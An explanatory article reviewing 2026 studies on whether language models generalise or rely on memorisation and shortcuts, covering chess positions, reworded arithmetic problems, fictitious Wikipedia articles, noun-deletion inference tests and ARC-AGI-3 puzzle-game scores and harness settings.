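With moderate instead of minimal reasoning, GPT-5's average loss fell by 77% in common positions, 85% in natural but unseen ones and 65% in random ones. It used about 3,400 tokens on a common position and 17,000 on a random one.

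Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. They point out that with minimal reasoning, the average loss in random positions was about 16 times that in common positions, and with moderate reasoning it was about 25 times. The improvement per 1,000 tokens was 3.8% in random positions, compared with 22.5% in common ones.

The paper's own results don't support this conclusion well. The largest relative improvement was in positions that do not occur in the database, where illegal moves disappeared completely. The ratio of 25 is partly due to GPT-5's loss in common positions, which was already close to zero, at about 12. Improvement per token is the total improvement divided by the number of tokens, so for the same total improvement it is lower in positions that take longer to work out.

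The comparison between model generations also depends on how much the models reason. From GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the average loss fell by 70% in common positions but only 6% in random ones. Pleiss and colleagues take this as a sign that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing. But GPT-5's loss in random positions fell by 65% when it could reason for longer, so the slowdown applies to answers given with minimal reasoning. OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since the study.

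### The same numbers in a new story

School arithmetic problems allow a more direct test, because researchers can change the story without changing the calculation. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) filled templates with new names and numbers, so most answers changed. *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead used language models to change the situation in each problem while keeping the numbers and the answer. For example, a plague that infects people might become a rumour that spreads. Human reviewers then removed faulty problems.

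They ran 14 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 4. The table shows the average fall in accuracy compared with GSM8K, the widely used set of school problems on which all the versions build:

| Version of the problems | Average fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Paraphrased | 1.2 |
| New story | 4.0 |
| New names and numbers | 2.4 |
| New names and numbers, then a new story | 8.3 |
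| Mixed changes, such as new numbers or irrelevant sentences | 5.4 |
| Mixed changes, then a new story | 13.5 |

Models that paraphrase well should handle the first version easily, and their scores fell only slightly on it. Adding a new story lowered scores by 4.0 points when the original numbers stayed in place, by 5.9 points when the numbers had already changed, and by 8.1 points when the mixed changes had already been made. This may be because models can sometimes recognise the original problem by its numbers and recall the answer. Singh and colleagues found a few direct signs of such recall, as models sometimes still gave the original answer when a rewritten problem had accidentally ended up with different numbers.

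But many of the new problems also seem harder. In one version, Arjun has $1,100 and spends all but $11 on four packets of crackers at $0.25 each and some packets of pretzels at $1 each. The question is how many packets of pretzels he bought. In another, the prices are in cents, and Priya "spent $1100" and ended up with 1% of her money as change. The intended answer to both is 1,088. The second requires calculating a percentage and converting units, and it is ambiguous, because the answer is 1,099 if Priya really spent $1,100.

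The selection of problems also affects the size of the drop. Singh and colleagues gave each new version to three older models and kept it if the models disagreed about the answer. If all three were right or all three were wrong, they kept it only if its wording was moderately similar to the original's. This favours versions that are difficult for at least some models. With the strictest filter, the average relative drop reached about 28%. The figures in the table therefore do not estimate how often a model would fail if a teacher reworded a problem.

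The results on other tests are a better argument for memorisation. Accuracy fell by about 5% on rewritten problems from a popular 2022 collection, hardly at all on a 2024 logic test, and not at all on a test from November 2025, which models had had little chance to memorise. The three tests also contain different kinds of problem, so age may not be the only reason the results differ.

Reasoning models did only slightly better than the others overall. Moderate reasoning reduced the drop in GPT-5's score caused by a new story from 3.4 to 2.6 points.

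### Documents about things that do not exist

In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) combined both kinds of change in one experiment. They wrote 12 questions about the introduction to each of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects. Then they made ten fictitious versions of every article by replacing the names, numbers and dates. They kept the structure intact, so events stayed in order and parts still added up to their totals.

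Some answers change with the facts, such as the number of years between two events whose dates differ in the new version. Others stay the same although everything around them has changed. A third group of questions can't be answered from the article, and the model should refuse to answer them.

All nine models did worse on reasoning questions that were changed so that the answer was different, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. When the answer stayed the same, the results ranged from a fall of 6.0 points to a rise of 1.5, and the fall was statistically significant for only three models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 7.8 points when the answer changed and 1.7 when it stayed the same, and the 1.7-point drop is too small to distinguish from chance. The changes had no consistent effect on questions that the model should refuse.

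Only 1.0–3.2% of the models' wrong answers to reasoning questions about fictitious articles matched the original fact. A model that had simply memorised the answers would give the original answer to the changed question.

The models did worse mainly when the answers changed, yet they seldom gave the old answers. One explanation for both results is that a model can answer a question about a real subject either by reasoning from the article or by using stored knowledge, which would supply some answers that the model would otherwise get wrong. With a fictitious subject, the model has only the article, so its ordinary reasoning errors become visible. If this is right, the fall in score measures how much stored knowledge had been helping, and the score on the fictitious articles is the better measure of reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, that score was 92.3% over all questions, compared with 95.7%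 on the real articles.

Tighidet and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. Stored knowledge can clearly also reduce accuracy. Accuracy was generally lowest when the researchers replaced about half of the names and numbers in an article, and it partly recovered when they replaced all of them. A half-changed article makes false claims about subjects the model still recognises, and the model seems to have difficulty overriding its stored knowledge.

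More reasoning did not close the gap between real and fictitious articles. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the gap was 3.1 points at low reasoning effort and 4.4 at both medium and high. A version of OLMo-3 trained to reason was much more accurate than the ordinary version on both kinds of article, but its gap was 2.4 points larger.

### Does robustness show understanding?

A model can do just as well after a problem is changed without understanding the problem. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) show why in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, using tests in which a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They damaged the sentences, for example by deleting all the nouns.

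To compare models, they calculated how much of its advantage over guessing each one kept:

(score on damaged sentences − chance) / (score on intact sentences − chance)

With three possible answers, random guessing scores 33% on average. A model that scores 90% on intact sentences and 60% on damaged ones therefore keeps 47% of its advantage over guessing.

On MNLI, a popular test from 2018, every model that answered directly kept 36–72% of its advantage without any nouns. The same models kept only 14–29% on ANLI, which uses sentences people wrote to fool strong models. The models might have memorised MNLI, since it is old and widely available. The researchers checked this for OLMo, whose training text is public, by searching a closely related version of that text. Items whose first sentence appeared there were no more robust than the rest.

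The better explanation is that MNLI contains clues that remain after words are deleted. Many of its contradictions contain words such as "not" or "never". If the second sentence is "The hotel does not have a pool", deleting the nouns leaves "The does not have a", which still suggests a contradiction. A simple classifier given only the second sentence labelled 54.3% of MNLI examples correctly.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 368 new items, based mostly on Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, so none of the models could have memorised them. Two language models wrote most of the second sentences, some in MNLI's style and some under instructions to avoid its best-known clues, and volunteers checked the labels. With nouns removed, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style items (50–75%) than on the others (37–57%). When the researchers left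 only nouns and verbs, which removed words like "not", all seven models tested kept more of their advantage on the other items instead. The set is small and only one volunteer checked most items, but chance is an unlikely explanation because each pattern held in every model tested.

The models were right 93–98% of the time on intact items written to avoid the clues, so they could draw the inference without them. But a high score on MNLI can't show that they did, because the clues alone are enough to answer many of its questions.

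In a test of biomedical questions, the models kept 64–89% of their advantage without the passages they were supposed to read, probably because they had already learned the facts. This supports the two-route explanation of the results on fictitious articles, since a correct answer from a model that has already learned the relevant facts is weak evidence that it used the passage.

Grok 4.7, the only model in the study that reasons before it answers, kept about the same share on MNLI (43%) as on ANLI (38%). This might mean that reasoning reduces the use of clues, but Grok 4.7 showed the same preference as the other models on the new items.

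The study removed words instead of changing problems, so it does not directly explain the results on arithmetic or Wikipedia articles. Its argument still applies to those results, because a score on changed items depends on what the change preserves or makes harder.

### Games without instructions

Another approach is to give models tasks that have no familiar original, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. Players get no instructions and have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. People solved all 135 games without preparation, but the best model available when the test came out in March 2026 scored 0.37%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*.

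The scoring makes low results look worse than a simple count of solved games would. For each level, the score is

(human actions / model actions)²

up to a maximum of 1, where the human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1% for that level, even though it solved it.

Scores then rose quickly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, up from a previous record of 7.8%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A model could get that score by solving every level with about 1.26 times as many actions as the person, or by solving some levels efficiently and failing others.

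Pleiss and colleagues cite the scores below 1% as an example of persistent weaknesses in generalisation, but within six months a new model had overcome most of this weakness. This is strong evidence against a fixed limit. The answers can't have been in the model's pretraining text the way a common chess opening is, because a player has to find them by interacting with the game.

Part of the rise came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a game and decides what it can remember between moves. GPT-5.6 Sol set the 7.8% record on the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model did far better when it could keep its reasoning and summarise older context. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new score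 as 38.3%. The weights were the same, so the earlier score had badly underestimated what the model could do. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts such general settings as fair, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. Astra's 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry notes forward.

Developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. Anthropic built Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and has not explained its improvement on the test. Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, Opus 5 wrote out the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that the creator of Witness thinks this pattern is consistent with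 training on similar games, though the test can't show what data Anthropic used.
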